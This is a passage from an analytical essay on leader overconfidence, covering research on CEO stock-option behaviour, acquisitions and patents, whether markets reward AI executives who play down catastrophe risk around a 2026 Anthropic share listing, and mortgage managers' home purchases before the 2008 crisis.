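A bluffer can tell investors that his system will soon outperform every human expert, and tell regulators that it is ordinary software. A founder who sincerely believes the first claim will find it harder to make the second, and the conviction that impresses investors may alarm regulators. None of the experiments gave people two audiences that wanted opposite things, so the results probably overstate how useful sincere belief would be to such a founder.

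One belief that would please everyone is that the technology is extremely powerful and could be dangerous, but that this company is the one that can handle it. Investors hear that the market is huge, recruits hear that their work matters, and regulators hear that somebody is being careful. If the company isn't safer than its rivals, the belief is overplacement, which makes a developer deploy sooner in Tan's model of a race.

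The closest comparisons for investors are the Munich interviews and the advice market, where people with money at stake responded to confidence when they couldn't observe ability. But an investor can spend weeks questioning a founder and calling former colleagues, whereas the employers in Munich had only one sentence to judge by. Schwardmann and van der Weele predict from their results that confidence is especially valuable to self-employed people who have to persuade investors and customers. Share prices offer a more direct test of this prediction.

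Recruits are more like the group members in the status experiments, because they work alongside the founder and see how her claims turn out. If they are as forgiving as the groups that Kennedy and colleagues studied, she can miss several deadlines without losing their respect. But a recruit who gave up a secure job because of a promised date has more reason to mind a delay than a student in an experiment. Recruits who mind can leave, and the founder may then hear less disagreement from those who stay.

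The evidence is weakest for regulators. They often deal with the same company for years and can demand its test results, which makes a confident manner less useful. A sincere founder can still cause them trouble, because penalties for knowingly misleading a regulator do little to deter someone who believes what she is saying. A hearing may not change her mind either, since the debaters' beliefs persisted after an hour of opposing argument. A regulator that asks for all the test results, including those the founder never looked at, doesn't have to work out whether she is sincere.

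## What overconfident chief executives gain and cost their firms

The experiments on persuasion involved small sums and brief encounters, but a chief executive can act on an inflated view of his ability for years, with other people's money. Economists have searched company records for the effects, which requires a way to tell who is overconfident.

### Measuring a chief executive's confidence

Most of these studies use a method from *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004), based on when chief executives cash in their own stock options. An option is a right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. Suppose a chief executive can buy at $20 and the shares now trade at $40. He can cash in and make $20 a share, or wait in the hope of more. An outside investor takes less risk by waiting, because he can spread his money across many companies.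 The chief executive's pay, savings and reputation all depend on one company, and he can't sell the options. A cautious chief executive should therefore cash in once the price has risen far enough. One who keeps waiting probably expects the shares to go on rising under his leadership.

Malmendier and Tate applied three tests to the heads of 477 large American firms between 1980 and 1994.

| Test | Who counts as overconfident | Number |
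|---|---|---|
| Holder 67 | Someone who at least twice kept options he could have cashed in after a rise of 67% or more | 58 of 113 |
| Longholder | Someone who kept an option until its final year | 85 of 661 |
| Net Buyer | Someone who bought company shares in more years than he sold them, over his first five years in the data | 97 of 158 |

The 67% threshold assumes that a chief executive has about two-thirds of his wealth in the company and a moderate dislike of risk. The tests agree only weakly about who is overconfident. The correlation is 0.25 between the first two and 0.06 between the first and third, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

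A chief executive might also keep his options because he has good news that investors don't. If so, he should profit by waiting, but those who waited past the 67% threshold beat the stock market only 46% of the time. He might be signalling to investors that the company is sound, though the financial press pays little attention to when executives cash in options. Or he might simply enjoy risk. Malmendier and Tate argue that a risk-lover should be happy to borrow for his projects, so his investment should depend less on the firm's cash than other executives' does, but they find that Longholders' investment depends more on it. Laziness doesn't explain the delay well either, since more than two-thirds of the Longholders made other trades in the company's shares or options in the two years before the option's final year.

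For a second measure, Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, compared the number of articles in five business publications that called a chief executive "confident" or "optimistic" with the number that used words such as "cautious" or "frugal". In 55% of the "confident" articles, the chief executive was describing himself, so the measure picks up displayed confidence and would count a good bluffer as overconfident. The measure's correlation with the Longholder test is only 0.1. Reporters may also call someone overconfident because a deal has already gone wrong, so Malmendier and Tate used only articles from before each person's first acquisition.

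The third method compares a chief executive's earnings forecasts with the company's actual earnings. An executive whose forecasts are repeatedly too high may believe them, or may be trying to hold up the share price.

*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) checked two of these methods against detailed assessments of executives' personalities. Longholders tended to have traits associated with overconfidence, but also traits associated with lower ability. The results for earnings forecasts were much the same. Overconfidence and low ability overlap, since a weak manager who thinks he is average is overconfident. But a Longholder's bad decision may be due as much to poor judgement as to overconfidence.

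### Spending the firm's cash

Overconfident chief executives can be expected to invest too much when their firms have plenty of cash, and to hold back when they would have to sell new shares. Suppose that investing I million dollars returns 20√I million. The firm should invest $100 million, because after that each extra dollar returns less than a dollar. A chief executive who overrates these returns by 20% will invest $144 million if he has the cash. If he has no cash, he has to sell shares at a price he thinks is too low. If the firm's existing assets are worth $100 million, he then invests only $108 million. If he also overrates those assets by 50%, he invests $89 million, which is too little.

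In Malmendier and Tate's data, investment rose by 23 cents more for each extra dollar of cash at firms whose chief executives met the Holder 67 test than at comparable firms. With the Longholder test, the gap was 50 cents among the fifth of firms that most needed to raise money by selling shares, and was not statistically significant among the others.

The study doesn't measure how much shareholders lost. In the example they lose little, since investing $144 million instead of $100 million lowers the firm's profit only from $100 million to $96 million.

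### Buying other companies

Acquisitions measure the damage more directly, because investors react to each one within days. Malmendier and Tate followed 394 of the same firms. Longholders made at least one acquisition in 16% of their years in charge, compared with 11% for other chief executives, and their odds of making one were 65% higher. Most of their additional deals were purchases of companies in unrelated industries.

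Researchers judge a deal by its abnormal return, the part of the change in the buyer's share price that general market movement does not explain. Over the three days around an announcement, the abnormal return averaged −0.90% for Longholders and −0.12% for other chief executives. Longholders were about 11% of the chief executives, but Malmendier and Tate attribute to them 44% of the shareholder losses around bids.

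These losses also help answer the objections to the options test. If Longholders kept their options because they had good inside information, or to signal that their deals were sound, investors should have welcomed their bids. If they were merely comfortable with risk, they should have done no worse than other chief executives. The newspaper measure gave a similar result for how often chief executives bought companies. Those whom reporters described as confident had 1.8 times the odds of making a first acquisition.

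An abnormal return reflects only investors' first guess about a deal, and the average may hide deals that go well. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that overconfident chief executives can earn higher returns during acquisition waves, when many companies are buying others at once.

### More patents, in some industries

The evidence on innovation is more favourable. Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, applied the Holder 67 test to 290 large American firms and counted their patents, giving more weight to those that later inventors cited often. Firms with overconfident chief executives scored about twice as high as other firms in the same industry. The gap shrank to 48% after the researchers allowed for how innovative each firm had been before the study began, and to 28% after they also allowed for research spending and other differences.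 So these firms seem to have spent more on research and got more innovation from each dollar.

Galasso and Simcoe explain the link between overconfidence and patents by the chief executive's concern for his reputation. A new technology that succeeds shows that he is talented, but one that fails may get him fired. A chief executive who overrates his talent worries less about failure, so he takes the chance. Galasso and Simcoe reason that success is more impressive in a competitive industry, where a weak manager would rarely beat his rivals to a discovery, and they find a stronger link in such industries.

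Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found a similar link from 1993 to 2003, but only in innovative industries. In one check in their *Internet Appendix* (2012), overconfident chief executives in those industries were associated with about 17% more patents and 28% more citations, with no gain in other industries. The researchers had less detail about each executive's stock options, so their measure could partly reflect a rising share price. When they controlled for five years of past share returns, the link weakened for all firms combined but remained in innovative industries.

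A firm can win more patents without being better off. Hirshleifer and colleagues report that overconfident chief executives were better at turning opportunities for growth into company value. In their 2010 draft, they found that overconfidence wasn't associated with lower sales, lower returns on assets or a lower market value relative to assets. That suggests the firms' research wasn't wasteful overall, though a gain would have been stronger evidence.

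Overconfidence could help a chief executive develop inventions but lead him into bad acquisitions. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that boldness offsets a manager's usual caution about projects inside his own firm, but that a self-important manager overestimates how well he could control another firm. Low ability might also explain the bad acquisitions, but it is a less natural explanation for the patents.

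### Suppliers and staff

If a chief executive's confidence persuades people, suppliers and employees should be more committed to the firm. Phua, Tham and Wei (2018), in *Are overconfident CEOs better leaders?*, argue that a chief executive who keeps too much of his wealth in the company shows others that he believes in it. According to The Ladders, the study covered more than 1,900 American companies over two decades. Suppliers stayed longer with firms that had overconfident chief executives and invested more in equipment or skills useful only for that customer. Employees of these firms were less likely to leave and held more company shares in their benefit plans.

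That helps the firm but may not help the people who commit to it. An employee with $100,000 of savings in her employer's shares can lose the savings and her job if the chief executive is wrong. A supplier that has built a factory for one customer is in a similar position.

The finding also complicates the options test. If suppliers and staff respond to how much of his wealth a chief executive keeps in the firm, even one with accurate beliefs has a reason to keep it there, to seem more confident than he is. He could lose a lot of money, but he might consider the risk worthwhile if it secured a supplier the firm couldn't do without.

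### Why boards appoint them

A board might end up with an overconfident chief executive because of how firms choose whom to promote, whether or not overconfidence helps against rivals. Suppose ten equally able managers compete for the top job and the board picks the one with the best results. Nine take ordinary risks. The tenth underestimates risk, so his results vary twice as much as theirs. He comes first 24% of the time instead of 10%. He is just as likely to come last, but that hurts his chance of promotion no more than coming second would.

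Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, show that a board acting in shareholders' interests can favour an overconfident chief executive, even though he sometimes makes bad investments. A cautious chief executive turns down risky projects that would benefit shareholders, who can spread their risk, so some overconfidence helps correct for this caution.

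Suppose a type of project loses $10 million on average, and a chief executive has a report estimating the profit on one such project. He should give the estimate and the average loss equal weight. Shareholders want him to go ahead if the estimate is above $10 million. If he weighs the estimate correctly, he also wants an expected profit of $10 million to make up for the risk. If he trusts the estimate more than he should, he sees less risk and wants a proportionately smaller expected profit.

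| Weight he gives the report | Lowest estimate he will act on | True average profit at that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Half (correct) | $30 million | $10 million |
| Three-quarters | $10 million | $0 |
| All | $0 | −$5 million |

The first chief executive misses good projects, the second does exactly what shareholders want, and the third accepts bad projects and has no reason to pay for another report. In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfident chief executives gather too little information, and boards fire those who are far too confident or far too timid.

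Overconfident managers can also be cheaper to motivate. Gervais, Heaton and Odean (2011), in *Overconfidence, Compensation Contracts, and Capital Budgeting*, study the pay that persuades a cautious manager to take worthwhile risks. Suppose a project has an even chance of success, and a manager will take it on only if he expects to earn at least $1 million on average. If he knows the odds, the firm has to promise him a $2 million bonus for success. If he thinks the chance is 80%, a $1.25 million bonus is enough, and the firm pays only $625,000 on average. He might recover some of the difference if other firms compete to hire him. But Gervais and colleagues find that a manager who is too overconfident harms himself by accepting pay that depends so heavily on great success that it exposes him to too much risk.

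Real boards may be less careful than the ones in these models. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) found that firms hiring from within tended to choose the more confident candidate. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Succession planning checklist*, the data covered 10,595 top executives between 1994 and 2016. Overconfident executives were more likely to get the job where directors were hard to remove or sat on many boards. Such directors may mistake a lucky gamble for skill, which would explain the promotions even if shareholders don't benefit from them.

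A board's knowledge may also affect what it gets from the chief executive it appoints. Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023), in *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?*, found the strongest link between overconfidence and breakthrough inventions where directors had both expertise and power. Firms with overconfident chief executives produced fewer breakthroughs when directors had power but little expertise than when they had neither.

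### Did the confidence cause the success?

Firms don't choose their chief executives at random. A firm that is about to invent something may look for a bold leader, in which case it would have earned the patents anyway.

Galasso and Simcoe examined 28 cases in which an overconfident chief executive replaced someone who wasn't known to be overconfident. Citation-weighted patents at these firms rose by 55% more than at firms where the newcomer wasn't overconfident. Comparing each firm with its own past rules out permanent traits, such as its industry, as the explanation, but the board may have already decided to change direction and chosen somebody to suit. Before the change, patents had also been rising about twice as fast at the firms that got an overconfident leader, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

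Success might also have made the chief executives confident. Galasso and Simcoe argue against this because patents were clearly higher only after a chief executive had first kept his options for too long. But he can meet the Holder 67 test only after the share price has risen by 67%, and investors may have pushed it up because they expected the inventions. Stronger evidence is that the link between overconfidence and patents was larger for chief executives who were also chairman and president, as it should be if their beliefs affected what the firm did.

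The same test makes it hard to count overconfident chief executives who fail. Suppose 100 of them each bet their firm on a new technology, and it works for 30. Only those 30 see their shares rise by 67%, so only they can qualify as overconfident. The comparison leaves out the other 70 and any losses to their shareholders. In Galasso and Simcoe's data, 323 of the 627 chief executives were unclassified, some because they had left too soon and others because their shares had never risen enough. The main results held when all 323 were counted as not overconfident. In the example, however, doing this would put the 70 failures in the wrong group and make overconfidence look even better.

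## Do investors reward AI leaders who play down catastrophe?

Investors can eventually see whether an overconfident chief executive's acquisitions made money, but they can't check his estimate of catastrophe risk in the same way. If investors pay more for companies whose leaders sound calm, those leaders have a reason to play down the risk, whatever they privately believe.

An AI leader can tell investors that the risk of catastrophe is low, that it is high, or that the industry should slow down. Investors have little reason to change their sales forecasts if a leader warns that AI might kill everyone but keeps building at full speed. They have more reason to do so if a leader calls for a slowdown, because developers that train new models more slowly need fewer chips.

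Investors might reward AI leaders who play down catastrophe, because warnings can bring regulation, lawsuits and resignations. Or they might reward leaders who warn of catastrophe, because a product that could threaten humanity must be extremely powerful. They might also ignore such statements and focus on revenue.

### Why share prices may not show the risk of extinction

Extinction would make every share worthless, so fear of it needn't hurt an AI company's shares more than any other company's. Suppose an AI developer and a chain of bakeries will each make one payment to shareholders in ten years, $200 a share from the developer and $100 from the bakeries. Ignoring interest, the shares are worth $200 and $100 today. If investors come to think there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead before the payments, the prices fall to $180 and $90. The developer's shares are still worth twice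 as much as the bakeries', even if the developer's own AI creates the risk.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the general argument. The price of a future payment Y is the average of M × Y over everything that might happen, where M is the value investors place today on a dollar in each case. If everyone is dead, M is zero. For two payments, Y and Z, that fall due at the same time,

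E[M × Y] / E[M × Z] = E[M × Y | M > 0] / E[M × Z | M > 0].

E stands for the average, and the average on the right-hand side covers only cases where M is above zero. The chance of survival multiplies both prices, so it cancels out of the ratio.

If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, a payment due next year loses 1% of its value and one due in 30 years loses 26%. An AI company that expects most of its profits far in the future could therefore lose more of its value than the bakeries, even if investors didn't care who caused the disaster.

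Damage that some companies would survive does change relative share prices. In February 2026, a widely discussed memo described how AI might disrupt the economy. Shares in companies it mentioned, including Uber and Mastercard, fell by 4% or more, according to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026).

### Looking at interest rates instead

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that fear of extinction should raise long-term interest rates, because lenders who might not live to be repaid have a reason to charge more. Suppose a lender wants 2% a year when she is sure of surviving. If there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies, she needs about 3% to get the same average return. Expecting AI to make everyone much richer should also raise rates, because it gives people less reason to save.

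In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues pointed out that inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

A reply in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing", which makes its effect on interest rates harder to predict. The argument also holds only if people act on their fears. Someone who spends his savings because he expects the world to end will be poor if it doesn't, so he may prefer to plan for the future in which he survives.

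Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, before and after 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields at some maturities fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and they did not depend on any one, two or three releases.

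In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, a typical release led investors to lower either their forecast of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and vast abundance, because extra money would be worthless in either. It would be odd if faster progress made investors expect slower growth or think such outcomes less likely, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. For example, wealthy households may save much of what they gain from AI, or AI may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. They also describe a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), in which yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

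Even if bond prices did reflect a fear of extinction, that wouldn't give one AI leader an advantage over another. The resulting higher interest rates would hurt every developer that borrows to build data centres, whatever its chief executive had said about the danger.

### What investors said in September 2026

In early September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, warning that leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives. One of his colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

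Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked market analysts and investors about AI doomerism. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when she asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and said the question didn't usually come up in meetings.

Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focusing on revenue, but he also made the case that alarm about AI could serve as advertising, because if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy more of it to defend themselves. He thought the attention also helped a company about to present itself to investors.

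The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that opinion was divided, and that some people feared the warnings would prompt the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about ordinary failures. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value because of a faulty software update.

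These are the opinions of four people, some of whom were describing what other investors think. Investors may also say a subject doesn't concern them but still sell their shares when it is in the news.

### The market after the call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and slower development of new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, backed him. (Whether they meant it is a separate question.)

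When markets opened on Monday, chipmakers fell sharply while some of their biggest customers rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Alphabet was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6%. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, closed down 3.36%, losing $176.6 billion in market value, according to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (郑, 2026) in the Chinese outlet Yicai.

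Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, suggested to Roytburg that this split reflects spending on data centres. If AI progress slows, the large cloud companies can stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they have, but Nvidia loses sales. Fear of extinction doesn't explain the split, since extinction would harm Google's and Nvidia's shareholders equally. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic would give Meta and others time to catch up. Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no developer had announced that it would stop training models.

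According to Luria, investors were punishing the prospect of slower building, not the admission of danger. If so, a leader could say that the risk is high and lose little, provided the company kept building. Investors might still favour optimists indirectly, because a developer that underestimates the danger has less reason to slow down. Investors who reward speed will then tend to reward such developers, even if they don't care what those developers believe.

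Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the two companies most involved, had publicly traded shares on 14 September, so stock prices could not show what investors thought of them. SpaceX did, but its share price also reflected its rocket business.

### Working out an abnormal return

To judge how much of a price change came from the news, researchers use an event study. They first estimate how a share usually moves with the market, often from about a year of daily prices. They then calculate

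abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average daily return when the market doesn't move. If the effect of the news might take several days to show, they add up the abnormal returns for those days.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48% on 14 September. If Nvidia usually moves one-for-one with the index (a β of 1) and α is zero, its abnormal return was −3.36% + 0.48% = −2.88%, or about $151 billion of the $177 billion loss. If its β is 2, the abnormal return was −2.40%, or $126 billion.

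The choice of index matters more. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 5.86% that day, according to 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026). The table assumes a β of 1 throughout.

| | Actual change | Against the S&P 500 | Against the chip index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.36% | −2.88% | +2.50% |
| AMD | −4.40% | −3.92% | +1.46% |
| Broadcom | −4.77% | −4.29% | +1.09% |
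| Micron | −5.25% | −4.77% | +0.61% |
| ASML | −7.25% | −6.77% | −1.39% |

Nvidia's stock did worse than the wider market that day but better than other chipmakers. The chip index is a poor benchmark here because the same news affected its other members. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns of this problem, which can make an event study overstate or understate the effect of news about one company.

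One day's return is also weak evidence. If Nvidia's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%, it will move by 2.88% or more in either direction about one day in seven. Larger falls than September's can happen without any talk of extinction. In early July 2026, the chip index lost 12% in two days as investors moved money into software companies (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*).

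### What else was moving prices

Nvidia's shares lost 8.32% in the five trading days after 4 September, but only the last of those days, 14 September, came after Amodei's essay. The shares had already fallen about 5% over the first four days, perhaps because investors were reacting to the researchers' warnings that week or just selling after a rise. On 27 August the shares had jumped 8.74%, adding $441.5 billion to Nvidia's value, when the company forecast revenue growth of about 70%. That rise was more than twice as large as the fall that the call for a slowdown seems to have caused.

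Other bad news arrived on the same Monday. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Subtracting the market's movement removes only some of this news's effect, because companies that borrow heavily for data centres suffer more than most when rates rise.

The speakers also sent several messages at once. Amodei warned of danger, asked for outside checks on AI models and proposed a slower pace. Some other proposals called for the government to impose a slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the same day that the panic had created a false choice between rapid innovation and safety. Nvidia's shares still fell, though they might have fallen further if he had said nothing.

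Regulation was a concern for investors. Ivan Feinseth, an analyst at Tigress Financial, named it alongside borrowing costs in ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026). In *AI safety warnings rattle tech stocks* (Lim, 2026), Cusson Leung of KGI Asia said that forecasts of demand for AI hardware had given too little weight to security, public acceptance and regulation. In the same article, Michael Chen of the wealth manager Noah ARK doubted that one statement would change AI's course.

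### Averaging over many events

Researchers can reduce the influence of chance by averaging over many events. If one day's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%, the average over 25 unrelated days has a standard deviation of 0.4%. Nobody seems to have published such a study of what AI leaders say about catastrophe. The closest studies are of news about what AI can do, or of AI risk in general.

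*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that companies whose shares usually move strongly with AI news earned higher returns than companies whose shares don't, and that the gap was larger around major AI model releases. If investors take a leader's warning about a new model's dangers as a sign of its power, the AI-sensitive companies should also do well after such warnings. Testing this would require warnings that come without a new product or a call to slow down. These are hard to find, because developers often describe a model's dangers when they release it.

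Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they covered. Shen then tested whether shares more sensitive to each kind of news earned higher returns, as they should if investors demand compensation for that risk. Only one of the four kinds tested gave a reliable result. Shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other known influences on returns.

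That category was labeled "misinformation", but it peaked mostly on news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen suggests that investors want compensation for holding shares that do badly when AI policy is unclear. The articles produced no usable measure for the category that includes AI safety failures, so the study doesn't show whether investors care about them. The study's findings on policy fit what the analysts said about regulation.

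### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before first selling them shares, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In it, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also acknowledged that its success depended on building the best models, but that their abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

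Companies can't freely choose how alarming a prospectus sounds. They have a legal reason to list anything that might go wrong, because shareholders can sue over a serious risk that they left out. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

Anthropic's filing was also worded more cautiously than statements by its leader, Dario Amodei. The key passage, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), describes concerns that people inside and outside the company have raised about AI without appropriate safeguards. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

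Some AI disasters would cost shareholders money without causing human extinction. Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Unlike the risk of extinction, the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt one developer should lower that developer's share price relative to those of unrelated companies, such as bakeries.

The same document told investors that AI would transform every part of the economy more than electricity or the internet had. An investor who read both claims could take the warnings as further evidence of how much the company might earn.

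### The price investors paid

The warnings didn't keep buyers away. On 18 November, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. It sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The next day the shares closed at just over $97, about 17% higher (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), while the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows.

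The first-day rise went to the buyers rather than to Anthropic, which could have raised almost $14 billion more by selling at $97 a share. New shares also often jump on their first day because companies and their banks tend to price them low. The 17% isn't an abnormal return in the usual sense, because without a history of daily prices, nobody could estimate how the shares normally move with the market.

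Revenue is the most obvious explanation for the demand. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. It was also the first company devoted to building leading AI models to list its shares, so investors who wanted shares in such a company had no alternative. Google, Nvidia and five other partners had agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the offer price, and some of them had business reasons to support the company.

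The listing is therefore evidence against the idea that investors refuse to back a leader who talks about extinction, but it doesn't rule out a smaller penalty. If the warnings had cut what investors would pay by 5%, Anthropic could have charged about $87 without them instead of $83, and the difference wouldn't be detectable from the price alone. The warnings could also have raised the price slightly. Amodei's views were already well known, so investors had probably taken them into account before they saw the prospectus.

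### Private investors

Private investors had also put a high value on a cautious developer. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026, before the listing. As a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance shareholders' interests against its wider purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this might lead some investors to value the stock less.

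A private company's valuation reveals little about the investors who stayed away. Suppose a founder's warnings put off 18 of the 20 funds she approaches. She can still raise all the money she needs at a high valuation if the other two are rich and enthusiastic enough. A fair comparison would follow cautious and confident founders with similar products and revenue, including those who failed to raise money. There seems to be no such study of AI companies.

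### The political cost of alarm

The government may penalize an AI leader who warns of catastrophe, even if investors don't mind the warning itself. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, possible consequences included investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment over government contracts or staff visas. The company still expected to keep speaking out.

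A share price can reflect this cost because it falls on one company. Suppose a $1.5 trillion company's warnings raise by five percentage points the chance of a government measure that would cut its value by a tenth. The warnings then cost its shareholders $7.5 billion on average. Rules that apply to the whole industry are different, because companies that play down catastrophe have to follow them too.

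Some of Anthropic's trouble with the government came from restricting how its models could be used, rather than from talking about catastrophe. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a national security risk. A competitor could warn of extinction without refusing those uses, or vice versa.

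The consequences of playing down catastrophe also depend on who is in power. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", so under his administration a leader who plays down the danger may avoid trouble that a more outspoken rival attracts. A government that shared those fears might be harder on leaders who had dismissed them.

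## How profitable optimism becomes sincere belief

A leader who gains by playing down a danger doesn't have to believe what he says. In the experiments on self-deception, debaters and would-be persuaders drifted towards the views they had to argue, but they had little to lose by being wrong. The Wall Street managers who packaged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis had years to come to believe that house prices would keep rising, and they could lose their own savings by believing it.

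### What mortgage managers did with their own money

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether people who worked in securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages into investments, expected the crash. House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%. A manager who expected the fall could have kept selling mortgage investments for the bonus, but he should have sold his own second home, or at least not bought one.

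The researchers picked 400 securitisation managers from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, who ranked below the top executives but worked closer to the market. The researchers compared them with two other groups of 400: analysts at similar financial firms who followed large companies other than housebuilders, and lawyers who matched the managers in age and location but didn't practise real estate law. Public records showed which homes each person had bought and sold.

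The table gives yearly averages for 2004 to 2006, except in the last row, which covers 2000 to 2010.

| | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 owners | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Second homes bought and moves to a dearer home, per 100 owners | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Price paid, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Return compared with keeping the homes they had in 2000 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

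The managers didn't sell their homes early, and they bought more homes than either the analysts or the lawyers. The gap was widest in 2005, when they made about seven more purchases per 100 owners than the analysts, after adjusting for age and whether they already owned several homes. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap with the lawyers that year could be. The managers' buying and selling also left them clearly worse off than the analysts, but not clearly worse off than the lawyers. These results are good evidence that the managers had no special foresight, and weaker evidence that they were more optimistic than other well-paid people.

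The managers' home purchases rose slightly relative to their incomes during the boom. (The income figures come from mortgage applications and are probably too low.) A manager who foresaw the crash might still have bought a house because he had a large bonus to spend, but if he expected the bonuses to stop, he should have bought one that was cheap for his income. Many managers then sold their new homes in 2007 and 2008, apparently because they had lost their jobs. Managers also don't seem to have tried to leave the risk with their lenders, which they could have done by borrowing almost the whole price. The typical manager borrowed about 80%, as the others did, and managers showed little sign of favouring states where lenders can't pursue a borrower's other assets.

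In a study of 161 managers who sold mortgage investments and 239 who bought them, the sellers did worse with their own homes, and their trading cost them about six percentage points more. If the sellers had known that the whole housing market was in trouble, they should have been the first to protect themselves. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, also did worse than managers at the firms that came through best.

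### Where the managers' optimism came from

The managers' purchases suggest sincere belief, because nobody paid them to buy a second home. But the purchases don't show that the bonuses caused the belief. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who reasoned well from what the managers knew might have missed the bubble. If so, the managers made an ordinary mistake that had nothing to do with their pay.

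Mortgage firms may also have attracted people who were already optimistic about housing, though the managers' behaviour over time gives some reason to doubt this. In 2000 they bought second homes and more expensive homes at about the same rate as the other two groups, and only in 2002, as the boom accelerated, did their rate exceed both. This looks more like growing optimism than a fixed enthusiasm for property. But lifelong optimists might have behaved the same way if they could only afford to act on their optimism once their bonuses rose.

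The sample could also make the industry look more optimistic than it was, because anyone who saw trouble coming and left the industry before 2006 wouldn't have been at the conference. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether managers had bet against housing in some other way, though they point out that such bets were difficult and risky.

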